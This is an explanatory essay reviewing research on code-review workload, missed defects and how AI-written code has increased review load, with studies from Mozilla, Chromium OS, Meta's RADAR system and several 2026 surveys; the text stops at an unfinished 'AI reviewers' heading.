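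Reviewers have long sorted changes before reading them. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, popular GitHub projects often had dozens of open pull requests to sort through well before AI wrote much code. Many of these projects began to require that a change pass automatic tests before a person looked at it.

Reviewers now also sort changes by who or what wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written pull requests, reviewers described deciding how much effort a change deserved before they began. One no longer reviewed broad AI-generated restructuring in a single pass. Twelve people, or 6 percent, gave shorter, checklist-like feedback on what looked like unedited AI output. But these habits were not robustly linked to the pressure reviewers reported, so they may reflect distrust of the code more than a shortage of time.

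When reviewers comment on only part of a change, they may have read only that part. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that added or changed instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. In 949 of them, reviewers commented on the pull request but not on the instruction file. These files are usually part of a larger change, so reviewers may have focused on the rest. Alternatively, they may have read the instructions and found nothing wrong.

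When people did review these files, they gave what Yang and colleagues call rubber-stamp approvals 18.9 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research on pull requests in general, in which 64.7 percent of reviews had no comments and 18 percent said little more than "looks good to me". Another study classed 14 percent of reviews as shallow.

These figures don't show how often people approve code unread, because a colleague who carefully reads a correct 24-line change, the median size at Google, may have nothing to say about it. The figures also don't show that load causes silent approvals, because they don't separate busy reviewers from idle ones. A rise in one person's silent approvals as their queue grows would be better evidence, especially for large changes that they approve within minutes.

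### A few people do most of the reviewing

A project's average review load is a poor guide to the load on its busiest reviewers. In the five large open-source projects that Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) studied in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, the busiest 20 percent of reviewers did between 75 and 84 percent of the reviews, with an average of 80 percent.

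| Period | Reviews by the median reviewer | Reviews by a reviewer at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 to 2 | 5 to 8 |
| Week | 1 to 2 | 11 to 24 |
| Month | 2 to 4 | 25 to 51 |

The ranges cover the five projects. A reviewer at the 95th percentile is busier than 95 percent of the others.

Suppose ten people share 100 reviews a week, with two of them doing 40 each and the other eight doing 2.5 each. If the number of changes doubles and everyone's share stays the same, the eight will do 5 reviews a week and may hardly notice, while the other two will do 80 each. The average rises from 10 to 20, but nobody in the group does close to 20 reviews.

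Part of the reason is how authors choose reviewers. In the survey by Ruangwan and colleagues, 18 of 25 authors picked people who had written or reviewed code in the same part of the program, and 15 picked people who had often reviewed their changes before. Six picked people known to respond quickly. Someone who reviews well and promptly therefore gets more review requests.

Open-source projects also have many volunteers who review once or twice and leave, which makes the distribution of reviews look more unequal. It may be more even in a company where reviewing is part of everyone's job. Hajari and colleagues found Microsoft's published averages similar to those of the open-source projects, but Microsoft hadn't published how its reviews were distributed.

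### Review queues at Mozilla

The most direct evidence on queues comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla accepted in 2013. This study, mentioned earlier, found that 54 percent of reviews missed a bug.

Kononenko and colleagues used later repairs to find the missed bugs. When a repair removed or altered a line, they looked up which earlier change had last touched that line and blamed it for the bug, provided that it predated the bug report. They counted a review that had approved the blamed change as a miss. The 54 percent is probably too high, because Mozilla's records don't separate repairs from new features. If a developer rewrote a line to add a feature, the researchers could have blamed an earlier change that had no bug.

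Reviewers tended to miss more bugs when they had more other requests waiting, both in Mozilla's code as a whole and in each of its three largest modules. The statistical model accounted for the size of the change, the number of files and the reviewer's experience, among other things.

Queue length had a small effect on the chance of missing a bug. The model codes a missed bug as 1 and a clean review as 0, so its coefficients are roughly changes in probability. The coefficient on the logarithm of queue length ranges from 0.017 for all of Mozilla to 0.045 for Firefox for Android. If these are natural logarithms, doubling a long queue raises the chance of a miss by only about 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 to 8 points for doubling the size of the code change.

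One reason may be that reviewers with long queues let changes wait instead of reading faster, so their queues would grow without much loss of care. Many developers also had requests that they never completed, and Kononenko and colleagues left out those still pending at the end of the year. Queue length is therefore an imprecise measure of how busy someone was, and measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

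More experienced reviewers at Mozilla missed slightly fewer bugs. Reviewers also missed fewer when more developers joined the discussion. But in two of the four data sets, reviewers missed more bugs when they commented more, perhaps because troublesome changes draw more comments. The models explain only 12 to 17 percent of the variation in review quality.

### Missed security defects in Chromium OS

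*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) suggests the opposite about experience. The study compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

The study used a case-control design, which comes from medicine. To find what causes a rare disease, medical researchers often start with people who have it, find similar people who don't, and look back for differences in how the two groups lived. This is much quicker than following thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill. Security defects are also rare, so a random sample of reviews would contain very few.

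To find the defects that reviewers caught, Paul and colleagues searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "unsafe". They found 7,572 comments, discarded most as irrelevant and examined the remaining 1,337 in detail. They counted a review only if the code looked vulnerable and its author accepted the point, either in a reply or by changing the code. To find the defects that reviewers missed, they took 239 security faults that developers later repaired and traced them to the 374 changes that introduced them.

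A statistical model then related the outcome to features of each review. Some of the results bear on load:

| Feature of the review | Odds of catching the defect |
|---|---|
| One more directory in the change | 24% lower |
| One more earlier review by the same reviewer, on any code | About 1% lower |
| One more unit of review time | About 1% higher |
| The change repairs a bug | 4.55 times as high |

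One percent per earlier review adds up, since some reviewers had done several hundred. Paul and colleagues say they have no definite explanation, but they suggest three possibilities. People who review a great deal may grow tired of it and become less careful, they may have less time for each change, or finding security defects may take special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Paul and colleagues advise managers not to overburden anyone.

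The number of earlier reviews is a poor measure of load. It counts everything a person has reviewed on the project, so someone who did 500 reviews over six years and has an empty queue today scores higher than a newcomer with too many reviews waiting. It also rises with time, so if the missed defects tended to come from later years, their reviewers would have higher totals for that reason alone.

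Review time is just as ambiguous. It measures turnaround, not time spent reading. As with preparation time at Lucent, longer times may be a result of finding defects rather than a cause, since a review takes longer when the author has to repair a defect.

The study's design can't answer these questions because nobody assigned reviewers their workloads, and the two groups differ in other ways. The caught group included 73 of the 83 race conditions, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, but only 9 of the 81 defects in which the program failed to check incoming data properly. The model doesn't account for the type of defect, so a reviewer who handles code prone to data-checking defects could look careless. The search words may have exaggerated the contrast, since a reviewer who spots a race condition will probably use the word "race".

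The numbers 516 and 374 can't be used to calculate a detection rate either, because each group came from its own search. The calculation would give 58 percent, but a longer list of search words would have raised that figure without reviewers catching any more defects.

### Reviews without discussion and defects after release

If overloaded reviewers approve changes without comment, code with many such approvals should have more defects later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, using Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two packages for graphics and image analysis. They compared each program's components by the number of defects developers fixed in the six months after a release.

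A study of Qt, VTK and ITK first examined coverage, the share of changes that anyone had reviewed. Components with lower coverage tended to have more defects in VTK and in one of the two Qt releases, but there was no clear link in ITK or the other Qt release. Fully reviewed components also had defects, and in Qt 5.0 they made up 222 of the 254 components with defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then took only the fully reviewed components and measured how much reviewers had taken part:

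| Share of changes | Link with more defects after release |
|---|---|
| Approved without discussion | Qt 5.0, Qt 5.1 and ITK |
| Approved only by their own author | Qt 5.0 |
| Approved faster than 200 lines an hour | Qt 5.1 |

In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five defects for an otherwise typical component if authors had approved at least 84 percent of its changes themselves. Predictions are rounded up to whole numbers, so an estimate of 0.1 defects counts as one.

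The measure of haste is the number of lines in a change divided by its turnaround time, which includes time spent waiting. A reviewer with a long queue may leave a change for hours and then skim it, so the measure misses much of the haste that overload would cause.

The findings did not replicate well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis with the original Qt data and then with data from Google's Chrome browser. The effects of the review measures varied between releases and depended on which of several overlapping measures the model included. For Qt 5.0, their model explained 62 percent of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61 percent without them. A component's earlier defects and amount of recent change were much more reliable predictors.

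Krutauz and colleagues then modelled how all the measures depend on one another, instead of treating each as a separate cause of defects, and found no direct link between review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files with a history of defects, and that history predicted the new ones. Approving changes without discussion may still let defects through, but counts for whole components are too crude to show it. They combine hundreds of changes of very different difficulty, and they don't separate changes that reviewers read carefully but didn't comment on from changes they barely read.

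### Do busy reviewers get the hardest changes?

Busy reviewers may miss more defects because they are the experts, and authors send them the hardest code. The following invented example shows how this could make the better reviewer look worse, even if load had no effect on anyone:

| | Expert | Occasional reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in hard changes | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Defects found in easy changes | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
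| Defects found in all changes | 66 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The expert is better at reviewing both easy and hard changes, but her overall score is lower because most of the changes she reviews are hard. If she also has the longest queue, researchers who ignored difficulty would conclude that long queues make reviewers careless.

This explanation is a serious problem for the Chromium OS result, because a large number of earlier reviews, the supposed sign of overload, is also a sign of expertise. The model adjusts for code complexity and the number of directories, but these capture only part of what makes a defect hard to see. Knowing the particular file seemed to help, since reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of its earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect. The reviewers who did worse were those who had reviewed a lot in general, which fits both overload and a habit of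 sending difficult changes to senior people.

At Mozilla, though, expertise alone can't explain why longer review queues were associated with more missed bugs, because the model compares reviewers of similar experience, and experienced reviewers there missed fewer bugs. Authors might still send harder changes to the busiest of several equally experienced reviewers. Change size and number of files are only rough measures of difficulty, and even a modest amount of unmeasured difficulty could produce an effect of 1 to 3 percentage points.

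Comparing each reviewer's busy and quiet weeks would control for differences between reviewers, but not for all the differences between code changes, because the busiest weeks often come just before a release, when authors are hurrying too. A stronger test would randomly choose each change's reviewer from those who know the code, as the Lucent experiment did with its inspectors, and record how many other reviews that person had waiting.

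## How AI-written code has changed reviewer load

The reviewers at Mozilla and Chromium OS did their work before AI tools could write whole changes. Code has since become much quicker to produce, and reviewers have more of it to read. Researchers have studied the effect using review-tool records of what people did and surveys of how people remember it.

### A company that set out to double its output

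*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as the number of accepted changes per engineer per month.

The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-authored, up from almost none. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

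Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the growth in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the growth among developers who hadn't started yet. Suppose Anna starts in August, and her output rises from 20 changes a month to 26. Ben hasn't started, and his rises from 20 to 22 over the same months, perhaps because a deadline is near. Anna's output grew by 30 percent and Ben's by 10, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18 percent (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). This is a difference-in-differences design, called staggered if people start at different times.

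The method assumes that without AI, the output of developers who started using it would have changed in the same way as that of the developers they are compared with. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But they chose when to start, and some may have decided to work harder in the same month. The estimated gain in output is about 12 percent immediately, growing to 46 percent at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter versions of the comparison gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

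The estimates cover how much code people wrote. The company's overall review figures have no comparison group. They compare the company only with its own past, and during the same months it also introduced AI reviewers and began approving some changes automatically. Those decisions may have reduced human review as much as overload did.

### Where the extra review work went

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. This includes changes that no human looked at. Excluding those changes, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many as before.

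The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Substantive review, with at least one comment written by a human, fell from 39 to 21 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the numbers involved:

| Human review | Per 100 changes before | Per 310 changes in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
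| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so the number per reviewer barely changed. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold.

He et al. used medians because a few people with very high volumes distorted the averages. The median describes an ordinary reviewer fairly well, but it doesn't show what happened to the busiest reviewers, who did most of the reviewing in the open-source projects that Hajari et al. studied.

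Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human reviewer. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from the first human response to the end of the review, even after allowing for size. The number of review rounds was the same. So the decline in human review affected the company's changes in general, perhaps because reviewers no longer had time to review every change or because they trusted the new automatic checks.

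He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90 percent of accepted changes went from first saved work to acceptance. For the whole company, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes with substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours before AI use took off to 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company-wide figure fell because more changes avoided this slower review, so on its own it would have given a misleadingly favorable impression.

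### Reverts and follow-up fixes

If reviewers had been letting through far more faulty changes, developers should have had to undo or repair more changes, but He and colleagues found no such increase.

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes at the company. For individual developers, the share did not rise after they started using AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as without AI, but 1.8 times as many changes overall.

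For each accepted change after the June 2025 target, the researchers then checked whether its author submitted a bug fix to the same repository within seven days. This happened about 45 percent of the time, and 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored changes. Busy authors submit more of everything, so this increase alone doesn't show that AI-authored changes had more defects. The researchers therefore also counted new features, which a defect in the earlier change shouldn't cause. Those were 4.8 points more common after AI-authored changes. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78), and the result over 14 days was much the same.

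Less reassuringly, at April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as without AI, compared with 2.1 times for new features and 1.8 times for all changes. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old defects or repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. The bug-fix count may also be inflated, because they sorted changes partly by title and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

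The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A company that merges many more obviously broken changes normally has to revert them, and this company's revert rate did not rise.

### Why thinner review did little visible harm

The simplest explanation is that the lost reviews had not been finding many serious defects. Few review comments concern the functional defects that lead to reverts. Most changes at this company had no written comments even before the target, so the company had less defect detection to lose than the fall from 39 to 21 percent suggests.

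A hypothetical example shows how small the effect on reverts could be, even if reviewers who comment do a good job. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes contain a functional defect, and that reviewers catch half of these defects when they comment and none when they approve silently. If they comment on 39 percent of changes, they catch about 4 defects and miss 16. At 21 percent, they catch about 2 and miss 18. If one in ten of the missed defects leads to a revert, the revert rate rises from 1.6 to 1.8 percent, an increase that normal monthly variation could hide.

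With 3.1 times as many changes, the total number of defects that get through would grow nearly 3.5-fold in this example. That total affects users and whoever is on call when the product breaks. Even if the revert rate stayed constant, there would be about three times as many reverts.

AI reviewers may also have caught problems that human reviewers no longer did. The share of changes with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If an AI reviewer has pointed out a wrong condition and the author has corrected it, a colleague may have nothing to add and approve the change without comment. Some of the fall in substantive review would then be harmless. But the company cut back human review while expanding AI review, so its records can't show what would have happened without the AI. Comparing changes that had only an AI review with similar changes that had no review would be more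 informative.

The company may also have chosen sensibly which changes to approve with little review, as Meta tries to do by approving some low-risk changes automatically. The records used by He et al. don't include the risk of each change, so this explanation is hard to check.

The measures may have missed the harm. The fixes test counts only fixes by the same author, so it misses repairs by colleagues, and it doesn't check whether the fix touches the same file. It comes up positive for almost half of all changes, so it is mostly picking up ordinary work. It also compares AI-authored changes with other changes, and both were equally likely to get human review. If less thorough review let more defects into both, the comparison would show no difference.

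Slow damage also had little time to appear, because the share of AI-authored changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. A crash on the front page leads to a revert within hours, but a calculation that goes wrong at the end of the tax year, or code that nobody on the team understands, may take much longer to cause trouble.

I am least willing to dismiss the last explanation, because He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and maintainability. Even so, the flat figures are not evidence of harm. AI review and the low yield of ordinary comments probably explain some of the result, but we can't tell from these records how much each contributes.

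### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

One company with an aggressive target may not be typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies monitor their engineering teams. They measured how firms changed after adopting AI coding agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and compared those changes with changes at firms that adopted the agents later or never.

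The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms. Agents raised the number of changes by 23 percent, but their effect on the number of tasks completed in the firms' project trackers was too small to distinguish from zero. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

A November version has data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

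| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent in completed tasks, but by November their estimate was above 12 percent.

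Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading these figures. He now thinks that review is still working despite the heavy load, and that the gap between code submitted and work completed is partly due to reviewers sending back faulty code.

The labour estimates fit his view quite well. Review labour rose by 43 percent and lines of code by 44 percent. If the estimates are right, the typical firm kept review time per line about the same by moving people from writing to reviewing.

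Firms can't easily add reviewers from elsewhere. In the same data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. If firms had picked reviewers at random, the figure would have been 17.2 percent. Few people know a given part of a program, and training more takes time.

This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues' finding that substantive review became rarer, because the average number of comments can rise while fewer changes get any. If ten changes get one comment each, there are 10 comments in total. If three of those changes get five comments each and the other seven get none, the total is 15. Something like this may have happened at the company in He and colleagues' study, where the average number of human comments on a developer's changes also rose after the target.

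The size of the increase may matter too. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's study had about a third more changes, which it could absorb by shifting people to review. The company with the target had three times as many. Teams might read more when the increase is moderate and start skipping reviews when it becomes unmanageable, but nobody has tested this across firms.

Neither dataset covers production failures. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and counting bug reports is very different from counting outages.

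### How much of the bottleneck is review

A bottleneck is the stage that limits how much a whole process can produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for one in the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, they estimated these combined effects:

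| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model's key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless unless human effort grows with it. They estimate 0.25, which is close to zero.

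A simplified version of one stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of code arriving and H the human effort available to deal with it, with both starting at 1 and counting equally:

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code grows tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and adding more code cannot raise it above that. This example assumes equal weights, but output has a ceiling of this kind whenever the elasticity is below 1.

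Demirer and colleagues show that AI's gains shrink before they reach users, but this is weaker evidence about review, which is only one of several likely reasons. The largest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes before anyone submits a change, so reviewers can't have caused it. AI tools may simply write long-winded code, which could explain the drop. Between submission and release, people also decide what to build and when to release it, and many personal projects on GitHub have no reviewer. Chen and Stratton's evidence is more direct because they measured the reviews themselves.

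### What reviewers say about their load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there, and used 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

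Only some respondents answered each question. The first column of figures in this table comes from between 638 and 905 people. The other two come from between 242 and 317 people who had worked as developers before AI tools and could compare:

| Experience when reviewing | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
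| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

In answer to a separate question, 56 percent of respondents said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. More than half also said that reviewing drained them more than before and that they had less patience for it.

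These answers fit the recorded fall in substantive review at He and colleagues' company, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers miss more. Reviewers may fall short of what they wanted to do because there is more to read, or because they now expect more of themselves. Respondents also had to remember how they worked a year or more earlier. About 9 percent of those invited took part, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. However, the answers were not all negative. Respondents said that descriptions had improved, and they were evenly split on whether changes lacked evidence of testing more or less often than before.

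Interviewees complained of authors who ignored comments and repeated the same mistakes, and one said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Survey respondents, however, said that ignored comments and repeated mistakes had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may see more of these problems.

Newman and colleagues asked respondents whether they had used AI for reviewing, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, and how often they did either. None of these was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for reviewing reported somewhat more difficulty, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.16).

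AI reviewers may still help despite this result, because people with too many reviews have the best reason to try them. One interviewee built a review agent after realising he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. If AI reduces such a person's difficulty from severe to average, a survey taken afterwards will show no benefit. The survey also had few non-users for comparison, since 82 percent of respondents had used AI for reviewing.

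In another part of the survey, 78 percent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4 percent said it had made it worse, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Different people answered this part, mostly by random assignment, so those who reported better reviews were not the same people who reported less thorough ones. Both could still be true of one reviewer, if AI finds defects she would have missed but the growing number of changes leaves her less time for each. In the same part of the survey, 54 percent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent said they worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI too much.

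### Who does the author's share of the work

Counting changes or lines leaves out part of the load, because some changes take more work to understand than others of the same size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanations, tests and responsible owner that a change lacks and the reviewer has to make up for. Even a correct change can carry a lot of this debt. For example, if the author can't say why the code handles an empty order in a particular way, the reviewer has to find out.

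Respondents said they were willing to review an AI-authored change if its scope was limited, the author had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and someone would answer questions and maintain the code later. These answers came from survey questions and hypothetical scenarios, so they are better evidence of what reviewers consider fair than of what they do when many changes are waiting.

Records of reviewer behaviour give mixed support to the idea that AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. At their own company, He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but reviews of AI-generated code were longer and had slightly more comments. Employees there can question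 the author in person and usually know whether the author understands the code, whereas open-source reviewers often deal with strangers.

In open source, some of the burden seems to fall on those unfamiliar contributors. A study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, cited in the same survey, found that the share of changes accepted from one-time contributors was about 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers who save time by turning away unfamiliar contributors will also turn away some who wrote and tested their code carefully.

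## Ways of keeping review thorough under heavy load

A team whose reviewers can't keep up can send them fewer changes, spread the changes more evenly, have AI read some of the code, or make authors do more before they ask for a review. Companies have tried all of these, but they have usually measured how long reviews take and how busy people are, and much less often how many defects the reviews catch.

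### Sorting changes by risk

Meta decided that some changes no longer needed a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, while the length of the changes people made rose by 106 percent. Together, these suggest roughly three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes more than 80 percent of the growth to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

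Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts each change through a series of checks and sends it to a human reviewer if any check fails. It first checks whether the change comes from an eligible source. Meta's AI agents work from stored instructions called runbooks, one for each kind of job. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. If a person wrote the change, RADAR checks the author's role and whether they belong to a team that is on call when something breaks.

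Static checks then examine the change without running it. A person reviews open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, and anything that requires an additional review.

Next, a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from trusted runbooks may pass if they are among the safest 50 percent. The usual limit is 20 percent for other AI sources and 5 percent for human authors. Departments can set their own limits, and one department in effect ignores the score for changes by bots.

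An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. Deleting unused code, adding log messages and tidying the layout count as safe. A suspected logic error, a security hole or a large structural change counts as a risk, and any one risk sends the whole change to a person. The AI must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

The change must also pass automated tests. If it does, it enters the product after a delay during which a person can still reject it. If a human wrote the change, a colleague usually reviews the code afterwards, unless it meets stricter criteria for skipping review.

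RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and accepted 331,720 of them. The accepted changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios are weak evidence that RADAR reviews well, because it selects the changes that were least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 changes cause an incident. Then 60 of the 1,000 flagged changes do so (6 percent), compared with 40 of the other 9,000 (0.44 percent). The incident rate is more than 13 times higher among the flagged changes even before review. RADAR usually selects much more strictly, so it might reach a ratio of 50 to 1 even if its AI reviewer caught nothing.

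The paper also calculates both rates per change reviewed, although RADAR accepted only 62 percent of those changes. If all the reverted changes were among those accepted, the revert rate for accepted changes would be a little over half the rate for other changes instead of a third.

Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they give the same two ratios for all 535,000 changes and no separate figures for before and after the threshold was relaxed. More relevantly, experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently decided that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote reporting this is awkwardly worded. They made this judgement in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

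RADAR is faster. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as written. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) interprets the figure as meaning that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, or a reduction of about 70%.

Sorting by risk is still sensible. In the earlier example of a reviewer whose load doubles, reading half of the code properly was better than skimming all of it if that half contained more than about 59 percent of the defects. A score that finds 60 percent of the dangerous changes in a tenth of the total would easily meet that condition. Adams and colleagues do not report two checks that Meta could use to test the rest of the system. One is to send human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR approves and count the defects they find. The other is to see whether reviewers now read the riskier changes more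 carefully, which was the reason for freeing up their time.

### Spreading the work

If a few experts do most of the reviewing, some of their load could go to colleagues who have time. Many review tools already suggest reviewers to the author, so a company can build workload into the suggestions. Microsoft's version, WhoDo, divides each candidate's expertise score by a penalty for open reviews:

adjusted score = expertise score ÷ e^(θ × open reviews)

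The constant θ determines how much a reviewer's workload lowers their score. If θ is 0.5, four open reviews reduce an expert's score from 10 to 1.4. One open review reduces a colleague's score from 3 to 1.8, so the tool suggests the colleague first.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that reviews at Microsoft took 14 to 21 percent less time with WhoDo, but Microsoft did not publish WhoDo's effect on workload. Ericsson assessed a similar system on 47 changes, found that it reduced neither workload nor review time, and did not adopt it.

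Meta tested whether to favour less busy reviewers in its suggestions, in a randomised experiment with 28,000 code authors. Half of them saw the usual five suggested reviewers, and the other half saw the same five reordered to favour people who had spent less time reviewing in the past week. When the researchers applied the new order to 1.2 million past reviews, the recent workload of the first person listed was 73 percent lower than under the usual order. In the experiment, it was only 18 percent lower.

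The test on past reviews had assumed that authors would accept the first suggestion. In practice, authors skipped suggested reviewers who had time but didn't know the code, and chose the first name for 20 percent of changes, down from 30 percent. Reviews took as long as before and reviewers spent as much time looking at each change, but Meta still adopted the new order of suggestions.

A simpler experiment at Meta worked better. Authors there can ask a whole team for a review, but each member may expect someone else to do it. For half of 12,500 authors, the tool also assigned one of the three most suitable people at random. Those authors' changes spent 11.6 percent less time in review, and reviewers didn't measurably rush. Assigning a reviewer this way shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of work.

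Balancing the load can also leave a project more vulnerable when people quit. Hajari and colleagues simulated this on the five open-source projects mentioned earlier by replacing one actual reviewer of each change with the person an algorithm would have chosen. They measured expertise as the share of the files in a change that its reviewers had worked on or reviewed before. They considered a file at risk if no more than one active developer knew it.

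| How the algorithm chooses reviewers | Expertise | Concentration of workload | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent experience of reviewing the files | +11% | −2% | +2% |
| People who would learn most | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Recent experience and low workload (WhoDo) | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| The combined rule | +3% | −12% | −28% |

Choosing reviewers who would learn the most backfired because many of them soon left the project and took their new knowledge with them. The combined rule uses WhoDo if at least three people know every file in the change. Otherwise, it favours someone who is new to the files but has contributed regularly over the past year.

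The combined rule did best in the simulation, but the simulation assumes that the chosen person does the review, and that assumption failed at Meta. Rigby and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Rigby is an author of both papers. None of these studies counted defects, so they don't show whether less busy reviewers catch more of them, or whether knowing the code less well cancels out the benefit of extra time.

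### AI reviewers

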